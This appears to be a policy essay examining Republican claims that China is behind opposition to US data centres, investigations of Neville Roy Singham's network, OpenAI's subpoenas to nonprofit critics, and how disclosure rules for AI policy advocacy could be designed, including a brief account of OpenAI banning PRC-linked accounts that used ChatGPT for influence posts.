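Neville Roy Singham is an American who founded the IT consultancy Thoughtworks, sold it in 2017 for $785 million and moved his business operations to Shanghai. He has since put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and think tanks, according to the CBS News report *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (Lynch and Jacobs, 2026). The recipients include The People's Forum, an activist centre in New York, the news site BreakThrough News and the research institute Tricontinental. His wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded the anti-war group Code Pink, which reportedly got up to a quarter of its budget from him. In 2023 the New York Times reported that the network promotes views that suit Beijing. Singham denied working for the Chinese government, according to Shomrim's *Code Pink and Other Anti-Israel Organizations Face New Scrutiny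 Over Funding*.

Members of Congress were pursuing these groups before the dispute over data centres. In April 2025 Senator Grassley (2025) wrote to the Attorney General and the FBI director about whether The People's Forum and Code Pink had to register under FARA. So Republicans did not start the Singham inquiry to protect data centres, though they later added data centres to it.

The main source for that addition is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (18 May 2026). NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes the institute as a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the crypto industry. The institute also campaigns for more American computing infrastructure. It alleges foreign influence through stories in Chinese and Russian state media, publications by Singham's network, and grants from European billionaires.

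Chinese state media did publish stories critical of data centres. In October 2025, for example, the broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for a jump in American energy prices. But these outlets published under their own names, and *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* points out that American and other international media have run countless stories on the same subjects.

The first report contains little about Singham's network and data centres. Most of the publications it cites concern American limits on chip exports to China, which Tricontinental has opposed since 2021. Its main source on data centres is a Code Pink article from January 2026 that criticised two Meta sites.

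A second report, in June, offers better evidence. It examines the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which the institute calls the network's political arm, and counts 21 of the party's campaigns in 14 states against about $23.6 billion of proposed data centres. Ten of the campaigns ended in local moratoria. But the first report counted at least 54 local moratoria nationwide, so by the institute's own figures the party was active in fewer than one in five of them. The party's presence also doesn't show that it changed the outcome. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that such groups, together with many angry residents, helped to stop projects in one or two places.

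The billionaires' money is the largest sum but has the weakest connection to China. The institute says that charities with foreign ties, including those of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation of the British billionaire Alan Parker, have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. It also cites the American Energy Institute's finding that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. The $39 million includes money for the groups' other work and, if both counts cover the same donors, is about 2 percent of the $2 billion.

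The institute's "cleanest single chain" starts with a $1,255,000 grant in 2024 from the Wyss Foundation to the education arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group and more than 230 others then signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a national moratorium on new data centres. The institute doesn't state what the grant was for. It treats the introduction of a similar bill by Senator Bernie Sanders 107 days after the letter as suspicious, but asking Congress for a bill is ordinary advocacy, and Anthropic went further by drafting a bill.

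The institute drew on tax filings, published grant lists and signed articles, and it writes, "None of this is hidden." Disclosure worked here, since outsiders could trace the money and argue about it, and this weakens the charge of secret influence. Nobody could run the same search on companies' gifts to groups that support data centres.

### What local opponents say

NPR cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. According to Masley, polls by the news site Heatmap found that registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025, and that 71 percent were opposed by May 2026.

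Opponents of data centres mostly give local reasons. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) quotes Food & Water Watch, which organised the December letter, on energy bills, water use in places with droughts, and pollution. Data centre developers dispute that they have raised electricity prices and promise to pay for their own power. There are opponents in both Republican and Democratic areas, and *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) attributes 55 percent of the opposition to Republican leadership.

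These polls alone can't settle the question of foreign influence, because a successful covert campaign could also swing opinion quickly, and its targets would sincerely repeat its arguments. Better evidence comes from people who look for such campaigns. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence online, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He said China's networks of fake accounts were hardly discussing the subject, and its state media seemed more interested in promoting Chinese data centres. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought the people objecting were real people with real opinions.

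Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a very large data centre in Utah, claimed that Elevate Strategies, a local consultancy for Democratic candidates, and the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah were operating for the Chinese government. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had alleged millions of dollars of Chinese money. Both organisations denied the claim. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions. He later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size.

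O'Leary had money at stake, as do many of the wealthy investors who promote the theory. Some people who want more data centres reject it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, called pretending that public anxiety is fake "the surest path to failure", according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*.

### Covert operations that touched AI policy

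At least one covert Chinese campaign did target American data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on 10 June 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned.

The first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted this material next to links to genuine news stories. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish work reports, including one on how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case the platform caught them.

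The second group produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its prompts resembled the work of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not identify the institution. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a standard scale for influence operations, which covers activity that stays on one platform and does not spread. Outsiders can't check the account records, and OpenAI had a reason to stress the threat because it needs data centres. Its finding that the campaign failed is more credible because it runs against that interest.

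Such campaigns have targeted an industry before. In 2022 a network of fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over a rare earths plant planned for Texas, and it later attacked two other companies with North American projects. The security company Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute both concluded that the network aimed to hurt competitors of China's dominant rare earths industry. American AI companies are an obvious next target, so it is reasonable for the FBI and the platforms to watch for similar campaigns.

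But donor records would not have exposed either operation. People who pretend to be American workers and mothers do not register as foreign agents, and no American charity was paying them. OpenAI found the accounts by examining how they used its product. Singham's case differs because his groups are public and The People's Forum has openly called him its donor since 2021. The public doesn't know whether any of his money comes from the Chinese state, or whether Chinese officials direct the work. If they do, FARA requires registration. Investigators are entitled to find out, especially if he moved the money through shell companies, as the press has reported.

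### What officials asked for, and what came of it

Republicans in Congress took up the institute's report within weeks. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker last updated on 2 November 2026, lists their demands.

| Date in 2026 | Who asked | Whom they asked | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Three House Energy and Commerce leaders | The FBI director and the President's science advisers | A briefing by 18 June on foreign campaigns against AI development | No later step by the committee on ICNL's list |
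| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton | The Justice Department | A full investigation of foreign efforts against AI infrastructure | No public reply; a grand jury inquiry into Singham became public on 29 June |
| 21 July | House Ways and Means Committee | The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental | Records of foreign contributions and contacts with Singham, under subpoena | Letters on 13 October that appeared to threaten depositions |
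| 21 July | Six House members | The Justice Department | A review of which AI advocacy groups should register under FARA | None public |
| 10 September | House Science Committee | Sierra Club, 350.org and others | Documents on foreign funders, and the groups' own analysis of FARA | None public |
| 23 September | Chairmen of Ways and Means and the China committee | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | An inquiry into whether groups broke the terms of their tax exemption | None public |

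The claims became stronger as they passed from the institute to Congress. The House leaders wrote of evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. The reports they cited point to funding, similar messages and shared ideology, but Portuondo notes that the reports do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and specific campaigns.

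Cotton (2026) wrote that various investigations had "found that the Chinese government is the network's ultimate paymaster". The phrase "ultimate paymaster" also appears in the institute's report, which attributes it to a Delhi police charge sheet in a case against an Indian news site. A police accusation is much weaker than a finding. Cotton's letter was about foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party", but it also included the $2 billion, for which the institute's main examples are Swiss and British. He conceded that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources.

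President Trump did not seem alarmed. Asked on 4 June whether he worried that China was funding the movement, he said he was not.

The criminal investigation is the most serious development. Schaper reports in *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation* that a Manhattan grand jury subpoenaed financial records and that the Justice Department confirmed the investigation. According to Lynch and Jacobs, it began as a FARA inquiry and widened to whether money had moved illegally through Singham's nonprofits and whether he had lied on their tax forms. Their account does not link the case to data centres or to Cotton's letter. Prosecutors had not announced any charges when ADN Cuba's *DOJ Reportedly Investigating Neville Roy Singham's Funding Network* appeared. An indictment for tax offences would not show that China had organised opposition to data centres, though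 supporters of the theory would probably present it that way.

Jason Smith, who chairs the Ways and Means Committee, told NOTUS that his committee had tracked Chinese money to nonprofits organising the protests. The money NOTUS describes is from Singham, an American citizen. Proof that the Chinese government had supplied it would change the case, but Smith has not published any.

### How these demands compare with abuse abroad

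The demands have been mild compared with those in Russia or Georgia. No American group has had to carry a label or stop its work over data centres. Prosecutors would have to prove to a jury that Singham or his groups acted for a foreign principal or broke tax or fraud laws. Just Security, a law and policy website, counts at least 16 grand jury subpoenas that judges blocked or prosecutors withdrew, 12 of them sent to perceived opponents of the administration. This is evidence that prosecutors have tried to misuse the power, but also that courts can check it, a protection that listed groups in Russia lacked.

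Congressional subpoenas get much less scrutiny from courts. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to let an anti-war nonprofit block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena for its bank records, because the Constitution shields members of Congress from lawsuits over such inquiries. A group can still refuse to comply and raise its objections if Congress has it prosecuted for contempt, but few charities can afford that. A group accused in a public letter of serving China has even fewer legal options. In this respect the letters resemble the reports of Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office, which left the groups they named with no remedy.

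The September request to the IRS comes closest to the foreign pattern. According to ICNL, the two chairmen asked whether groups had broken the terms of their tax exemption by "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction". An earlier request, in April, concerned political activity by groups with alleged links to China, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). The September request also complained about statements on a domestic policy question. If officials could revoke a tax exemption over a claim about electricity prices that they considered disinformation, they could do the same to a charity that warned about AI or one that praised it. Nina Olson of the Center for Taxpayer Rights told NOTUS that using the IRS against disfavoured ideas breeds distrust of the agency and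 invites the other party to retaliate.

The list of targets is also growing. The first demands went to three groups that Singham funds. By September the Science Committee was writing to the Sierra Club and 350.org, two large environmental organisations, about their foreign funders in general. In its July letter, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) asked whether "any organizations" engaged in lobbying or public advocacy on AI infrastructure or export controls should register. Many AI safety groups work on export controls, usually to support them, so the question covers groups whose position is the opposite of Beijing's.

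Only Gooden's wording is broad enough to include companies. State-backed funds from the Gulf have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which lobby on these subjects, but the other letters cover only opponents of AI development. A neutral inquiry into foreign money in AI policy would cover both companies and opponents.

The FRONT Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require certain tax-exempt organisations to register under FARA if they receive money from a "foreign country of concern", according to *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*. It would cover far fewer donors than Hungary's 2017 law did, but both rest on the assumption that money is enough to show a relationship.

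### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, senior officials attacked effective altruism, the movement behind several of the philanthropies that fund AI safety work. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous".

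The movement is a fair subject for criticism, since many of its members work on safety at the leading AI companies and its donors have paid for fellows in congressional offices. Officials are entitled to argue that its fears are exaggerated and that a slowdown would help China. The campaign did not impose legal penalties for belonging to the movement or taking its money, and Forlini reports no demand for donors' names.

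The slogan is nearly useless, though, as a guide to who influences AI policy. It names no grant, recipient or sum, and it presents a movement with many American members as opposed to "Americanism". The Russian label has the same defect. The slogan also attributes to one movement a concern that is much more widely shared. In the same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who run companies with very different interests from a charity's, also publicly warned about AI.

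Forlini suggests that the attacks may have backfired, citing a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but one poll can't show that. A greater worry is that officials could use the slogan to choose whom to investigate, since the President had already directed terrorism task forces towards nonprofits in NSPM-7. No public evidence so far connects the slogan to that directive.

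### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Private companies in a lawsuit can also demand donor records. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, sued to challenge its conversion into a more conventional business. More than 60 nonprofits formed a separate coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to press for the company's charitable assets to stay in public service. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition. OpenAI asked for internal communications about their organising and funding and looked for ties to Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

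The best-known account came from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. He wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home, seeking his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics and imply that Musk was behind them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, which raised questions about who funded it.

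Kwon's question was legitimate, because regulators and the public would want to know if a competitor were secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. But messages to legislators about a state bill have little to do with whether Musk gave a group money. The coalition members also complained that the subpoenas could damage their credibility merely by suggesting a link to Musk.

Recipients of a civil subpoena have better safeguards than recipients of a congressional demand. They can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, and the judge must consider whether the request is relevant and whether answering it would cost too much. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California protected a ballot campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit, reasoning that exposing them would deter people from taking part in politics. That precedent favours the nonprofits.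 The Chronicle's January 2026 account mentions no ruling on OpenAI's requests.

A small group has to hire a lawyer before a judge will hear its objection to a demand for records, and handing over its internal messages shows an opponent how it plans its campaigns. OpenAI could have asked each group whether Musk or his companies had given it money or directed its work, and requested documents only if the answer was yes.

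## How disclosure rules for AI policy advocacy could be designed

A subpoena reaches only the groups that an official or a rival has singled out, while a general disclosure rule applies to everyone who does a certain thing, such as buying an election advertisement or testifying on a bill. Several such rules exist or are before legislatures. Nobody wrote them with AI in mind, but they can be tested against the cases that filings and reporters have already revealed.

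### Tracing election money to its source

Arizona already has an original-source disclosure rule, the Voters' Right to Know Act, which more than 70 percent of its voters backed in November 2022. The Act applies to groups that raise money from others and, in one election cycle, spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide campaigns or $25,000 in other campaigns. It covers campaigns about ballot measures as well as candidates, but does not apply to people or companies that spend their own money directly.

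A group must warn donors that it may spend their money on campaign media and that their names may then become public. Donors can refuse, and the group must wait 21 days or get their written consent before spending the money. According to the Arizona Legislature's *16-973. Disclosure reports; exceptions*, a group that passes the threshold has five days to report everyone who gave more than $5,000, including those who gave through other organisations. Its advertisements must name its three largest original donors.

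Tracing money to its original source can fail because an organisation that gives more than $5,000 has to reveal where its own money came from only if the group receiving it asks in writing. Chief Justice Ann Timmer found this curious in her majority opinion in the Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), because nothing expressly requires the group to ask.

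The court voted 4–3 on 29 June 2026 to reject the claim that the Act is unconstitutional in general. It let two conservative groups and two anonymous donors return to a trial court to argue that the Act chills their own speech. The groups say they have received death threats. They sued only under Arizona's constitution, but federal courts have not been hostile to such laws either. In *Americans for Prosperity v. Meyer*, a federal judge in Arizona dismissed a First Amendment challenge, with limited leave to amend. Federal appeals judges also refused to block an Alaska rule that makes donors report their own gifts, according to Courthouse News.

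The best objection to tracing comes from Justice Kathryn King's dissent, described in *Arizona Supreme Court upholds dark money law* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2026). King imagined a woman who gives her church $5,100 over a year. The church passes the money to a social justice group, which passes it to an immigrant relief organisation, which buys advertisements against cooperating with federal immigration officers. The state would then publish the woman's name, address, occupation and employer as a funder of advertisements she may detest. The opt-out ought to protect her, but Timmer conceded that the Act does not specify who must offer it to donors further up the chain.

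A higher disclosure threshold would remove most of this problem. The largest known gifts to the AI election networks range from $500,000 to $25 million, so a $50,000 threshold would exempt people like King's churchgoer while leaving out little useful information.

The DISCLOSE Act would apply a similar rule to federal elections. Under the latest version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3991* (2026), a group that spends more than $10,000 on campaigns in a two-year cycle would have 24 hours to name everyone who gave it $10,000 or more. Giving money to another group would count as campaign spending if the giver earmarked it for elections, discussed that use with the recipient, or had reason to know that the recipient would spend at least $50,000 on campaigns within two years. Donors could stay private by forbidding election use in writing, and a group could instead keep a separate election account and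 name only the donors to that account.

The bill doesn't cover 501(c)(3) charities, so the churchgoer's identity would stay private. It also wouldn't reveal who funds any other charity, even one with a single rich backer, though charities may not legally pay for election work.

All 47 senators who caucus with the Democrats and 139 House Democrats sponsor the updated DISCLOSE Act, according to *Whitehouse, Pappas, and Colleagues Reintroduce Updated DISCLOSE Act* (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked earlier versions in 2012 and twice in 2022. GovInfo (2026) lists the bill's introduction on 4 March as the last action, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

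Arizona keeps a donor's name private if publishing it would probably expose the donor or the donor's family to a serious risk of physical harm. That would not protect an AI company employee who fears losing a job over a gift to a campaign for regulation. The DISCLOSE Act would cover serious threats, harassment or reprisals, which might include a dismissal. It would not cover criticism or social ostracism. The advocacy group would have to prove the risk with specific evidence and reapply every four years.

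### Naming the sponsor where people meet the message

Filings help reporters and rival campaigns, but few followers of a lifestyle influencer will read one. The DISCLOSE Act's sponsors have expanded the bill to cover payments to influencers who promote or attack a federal candidate. That change would not have covered the posts praising American AI. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the group behind them, Build American AI, planned from the start to run issue ads and leave elections to its parent super PAC.

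The European Union has a broader rule. Since October 2025, its regulation on political advertising has required a label naming the sponsor on paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, whether or not they mention a candidate. Google and Meta responded by refusing political ads on their European services, so the rule probably shut out some campaigns that were open about their funding along with those that hid it.

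An accurate label can also be uninformative. "Paid for by Build American AI" names the sponsor, but most viewers would not know who funds it. In the experiments with attack advertisements, a list of top donors seemed to have more effect than a notice naming only an unfamiliar group. Arizona's requirement to name the three largest original donors fits that evidence better than the European label does.

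Legislative hearings are the easiest place to ask about funding, because there are few witnesses and the people who need the answer are in the room. The US House of Representatives already requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject. It does not require them to list funding from companies or philanthropies. Someone from a think tank could testify against licensing AI models without mentioning a million-dollar grant from a company that would need a licence. Adding large private funders to the form would require a change to House rules but not a new law. It would not cover private briefings, where much of the persuading happens.

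### Rules aimed at foreign governments

In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive on paid lobbying and similar work for governments outside the EU. The European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025) would define this work to include organising events, taking part in consultations or parliamentary hearings, running social media campaigns, and drafting position papers. Anyone doing such work for a foreign government, or for an organisation whose actions can be attributed to one, would have to register before starting. The proposal excludes diplomacy, media services, legal advice and academic research, according to The Brussels Times.

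The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) describes a system of linked national registers. Each organisation would register where it is established, and the member state whose officials it targets would enforce the rules. EU governments agreed their position on 2 December 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

The directive would not cover private money unless a government controls it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Coefficient Giving are all foreign organizations in Brussels, but the directive would not require any of them to register for work on their own behalf. They may still have to join the EU's separate Transparency Register if they want meetings with commissioners.

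Proposals to reform FARA would move American law in the same direction. ICNL wants Congress to define the agency relationship more clearly, count only foreign governments and political parties as foreign principals, and narrow the activities that trigger registration. A task force of the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, published recommendations in 2021. Congress has not adopted these changes, and the Justice Department's proposed regulations would still cover private foreign funders.

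ICNL's case rests partly on the burdens of registration. The fees are small, at $305 to register and $305 for each supplemental statement. But some staff may refuse to sign a personal registration for fear of harming their careers, and reporting contact with a dissident abroad could endanger that person. Registrants were also ineligible for the government's forgivable COVID-19 loans, and the government later took some who had accepted them to court. This exclusion is a small American example of what made foreign laws most harmful, the loss of rights unrelated to disclosure.

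If FARA were narrowed, a foreign AI company could pay an American publicist to campaign against export controls without either of them registering under it, and the LDA would cover only the work that involved contact with officials. This gap would matter less if a general rule covered all large funders of advocacy, foreign or domestic.

### Voluntary standards

Transparify, a small research initiative, began rating think tanks in 2014, giving them zero to five stars for how fully their websites showed who funded them. A think tank earned five stars by naming all its donors and showing how much each had given for which projects. Some think tanks published more after Transparify contacted them. Transparify stopped issuing regular ratings after 2018.

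The Quincy Institute now scores American think tanks in a similar way. Early in 2025 it found that more than a third of 50 leading ones revealed nothing about their donors. Ratings can therefore lead organisations that care about looking open to disclose more, but after a decade of ratings many still disclose nothing.

### What each rule would have revealed

The table applies the rules to four cases, as if each rule had been in force where the case took place and had covered the relevant elections or officials. The cases are the child safety coalition that OpenAI funded, the influencer posts that Build American AI paid for, the money that Public First Action passed to its super PACs, and a British foundation's grant to an American AI safety charity that writes reports and briefs congressional staff.

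| Rule | OpenAI's coalition | Influencer posts | Public First Action | Foreign foundation's grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's Act | OpenAI's name, to the public, within five days of heavy spending on ballot advertising; nothing in the emails to charities | Nothing | Original donors above $5,000, to the public, within five days of passing the threshold | Nothing |
| DISCLOSE Act | Nothing | Nothing, because the posts backed no candidate | Donors of $10,000 or more, to the public, within 24 hours | Nothing |
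| Sponsor label on paid policy posts | Nothing in the emails | Build American AI's name, to viewers, with each post | Nothing about the donors | Nothing |
| Funding statement by witnesses, extended to private funders | OpenAI's name, to legislators, if the coalition testified | The nonprofit's large funders, if it testified | Its large donors, if it testified | The foundation's name, to legislators, if the charity testified |
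| EU directive, or FARA limited to governments and parties | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless a foreign government stood behind the foundation |
| Voluntary code with Transparify's five-star standard | OpenAI's name, to any charity that checked the website before signing | Build American AI's donors, on its website but not in the posts | All its donors, on its website | The foundation's name, the sum and the project, on the charity's website |

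The original-source rules would work best for Public First Action, the case involving the most money. They would identify the donors who supplied the $24.3 million for the super PACs. But they would probably not cover the group's largest known donor, Anthropic, because both laws exempt gifts that the donor has barred from election use.

None of the legal rules would have required the emails that misled the charities to name OpenAI, because the emails were neither advertisements nor lobbying. A simple rule would fit the case better by requiring anyone who asks an organisation to endorse a campaign to name the campaign's main funder in the request. This would need no register or list of small donors. Charities could also immediately start refusing to endorse a campaign until they know who is funding it.

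The current FARA might force a charity to register because of a grant from a British foundation, although a congressional aide would learn about as much from the foundation's name as from a domestic funder's. Narrowing FARA would end any such requirement, but the foundation's name might then appear nowhere unless the charity published it or a hearing form required it. Requiring any charity to name large funders of its policy work would reveal both the British grant and an identical American one.

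Tracing donors also doesn't show who ultimately receives the money. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission had hidden their real suppliers behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The DISCLOSE Act would require a group to report the name and address of anyone it paid more than $1,000 for campaign work, but a group could meet that requirement by naming a new Delaware shell company. The bill would make some reporting groups identify their own owners, but not their suppliers' owners.

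### How officials could misuse each rule

Foreign governments used disclosure laws against critics where the law was triggered by foreign money, attached a damaging label, or gave one ministry control. Well-intentioned laws are worth checking for the same features.

| Rule | Trigger | Label | Who enforces it | Floor for donors | Protection for people at risk | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
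| Arizona's Act | Spending on campaign media | Top three donors on advertisements | Citizens Clean Elections Commission; civil penalties only | $5,000 | Serious risk of physical harm | Courts |
| DISCLOSE Act | Spending on federal campaigns and judicial nominations | Top funders on advertisements | FEC | $10,000 | Serious threats, harassment or reprisals | Courts |
| EU rule on political advertising | Paying for a political message | Sponsor's name | National authorities | No donor list | No specific exemption | Courts |
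| House witness form | Testifying | None | The committee | None | Redactions for privacy or security | None outside the House |
| EU directive | Paid work for a foreign government | Entry in a register | National authorities | Does not apply | Officials may withhold details that endanger someone's rights | Courts; Parliament also wants a warning before any penalty |
| FARA today | Work for any foreign principal | Notice on materials | Justice Department | None | No general exemption | Courts |
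| Voluntary code | Joining | None | Whoever runs the code | As the code sets it | Usually anonymity for some donors | Leaving |

Arizona's law is well designed overall. It applies based on a group's conduct, treats domestic and foreign donors the same, and does not expose a wrongly accused group to prison. Its weakest point is its narrow protection for donors at risk, which the trial court may now have to examine.

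The DISCLOSE Act would extend the ban on foreign election spending to state ballot measures, using FARA's definitions to decide who counts as foreign or as a foreigner's agent. A charity with a British grant might then be unsure whether it could campaign on a ballot measure about AI, because its status under FARA is uncertain. The larger risk with most of the bill is that nobody would enforce it, since the FEC needs four votes to act.

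The EU directive covers only work done on behalf of foreign governments, which is a much better trigger than the one in Hungary's 2017 law. The danger is that the national governments' negotiating position would let them keep or introduce extra measures and would remove the ceiling on penalties. That position prohibits extra measures that amount to arbitrary restrictions on particular organisations, but a government that wanted to harass its critics would be the first judge of what was arbitrary. The Parliament's version is safer because it would require independent authorities and a warning before any sanction. It also aims to avoid "a climate of distrust" that would deter people from funding groups.

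A committee chair could misuse even the witness form by questioning only witnesses they disagree with about their answers. Requiring the same form from every witness limits the damage, because an ally's funders are still on the public record if the chair ignores them.

### Companies and philanthropies

Many people would require more disclosure from companies than from philanthropies. Nvidia profits if Congress loosens export controls, while a foundation that funds a report on the same subject normally earns nothing from the outcome. On this view, disclosure rules should focus on financial interest because listeners most need to know about it.

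Commercial and philanthropic funding are hard to separate in AI policy. Two of the best-known philanthropists in AI safety invested in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that owns a large share of OpenAI, so its grants are philanthropic but come from a body with a stake in the industry. A rule that covered only companies would also encourage executives to give personally, as the Brockmans did, or through a foundation. Officials would have to decide which motives were commercial, and a hostile government could abuse that power.

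The hardest objection to treating companies and charities alike is that equal rules can affect them unequally. A company that buys its own advertisements under Arizona's law has no donors to report. A charity that pools gifts from 40 people to answer those advertisements must report everyone who gave more than $5,000. The company discloses only its own well-known name, while the charity's disclosures include private people who may lose friends or work. A high reporting threshold narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, because a cause with many moderately wealthy supporters will always have more to disclose than a cause with one corporate sponsor.

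### Whether 501(c)(4) groups should name their donors

Transformer argued that transparent funding isn't vital for holding events or running polls, but that a 501(c)(4) group becomes a problem once it sends money to super PACs. Both original-source laws make much the same distinction between election spending and other advocacy. The Campaign Legal Center, which calls for rules that make it easier to "follow the money", also focuses its case on elections.

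The influencer campaign is the obvious problem for that position. Build American AI wants to shape what Congress enacts, and an ad about a bill can affect the law as directly as an ad about a candidate. Drawing a line between the two also benefits groups that do careful accounting, because money given for one purpose frees up money for the other.

Requiring every 501(c)(4) group to name its large donors would close those gaps but create a worse problem, because a group's opponents, and any official who disliked it, would have a list of people to pressure, whatever the group had done. The Supreme Court's *Bonta* ruling also makes such a broad rule hard to defend. Supporters of the DISCLOSE Act argue in its text that *Bonta* did not concern campaign finance. That suggests the bill could survive a court challenge, though it is doubtful that a much broader one would.

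The DISCLOSE Act already contains an example of a middle position. It would cover advertisements about nominees for federal judgeships, who are confirmed by the Senate rather than elected. Congress could extend the same duty to groups that spend heavily on advertisements and paid posts about a pending bill. It could exempt donors who give less than perhaps $50,000 and those who can show a risk of reprisal. Such a rule would have revealed the largest funders of the influencer campaign only if the posts had mentioned legislation. The "I'm Team USA" message did not, and a rule broad enough to cover it would also cover other patriotic videos.

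### Whether a voluntary code would be enough

A voluntary code for AI groups could start next month without giving officials new power, and it could cover the direct company gifts to think tanks that no American law makes public. Coefficient Giving's public list of grants shows that a large funder can disclose what it gives. A useful code would ask each member to publish funders above a set amount within, say, 30 days, to name its main funder in reports, testimony and requests for endorsements, and to report how much of its money came from anonymous donors.

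The groups with the most to hide would not join a voluntary disclosure code. Those that joined would give their opponents a list of their donors and get nothing comparable in return. Public First Action's silence about its donors suggests that a group's good intentions do not reliably predict whether it would sign. A code with easy terms could do harm by letting a group look open while naming only its respectable funders.

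Other organizations can make it harder for advocates to avoid disclosure, as the EU's institutions did with their register. A philanthropy could require its grantees to publish their funders. A newspaper could ask the same of anyone who submits an opinion piece, as could a congressional office of every outside group that offers it a draft bill. None of these steps would need a statute, and they would apply equally to a safety charity and a chip maker's trade association.
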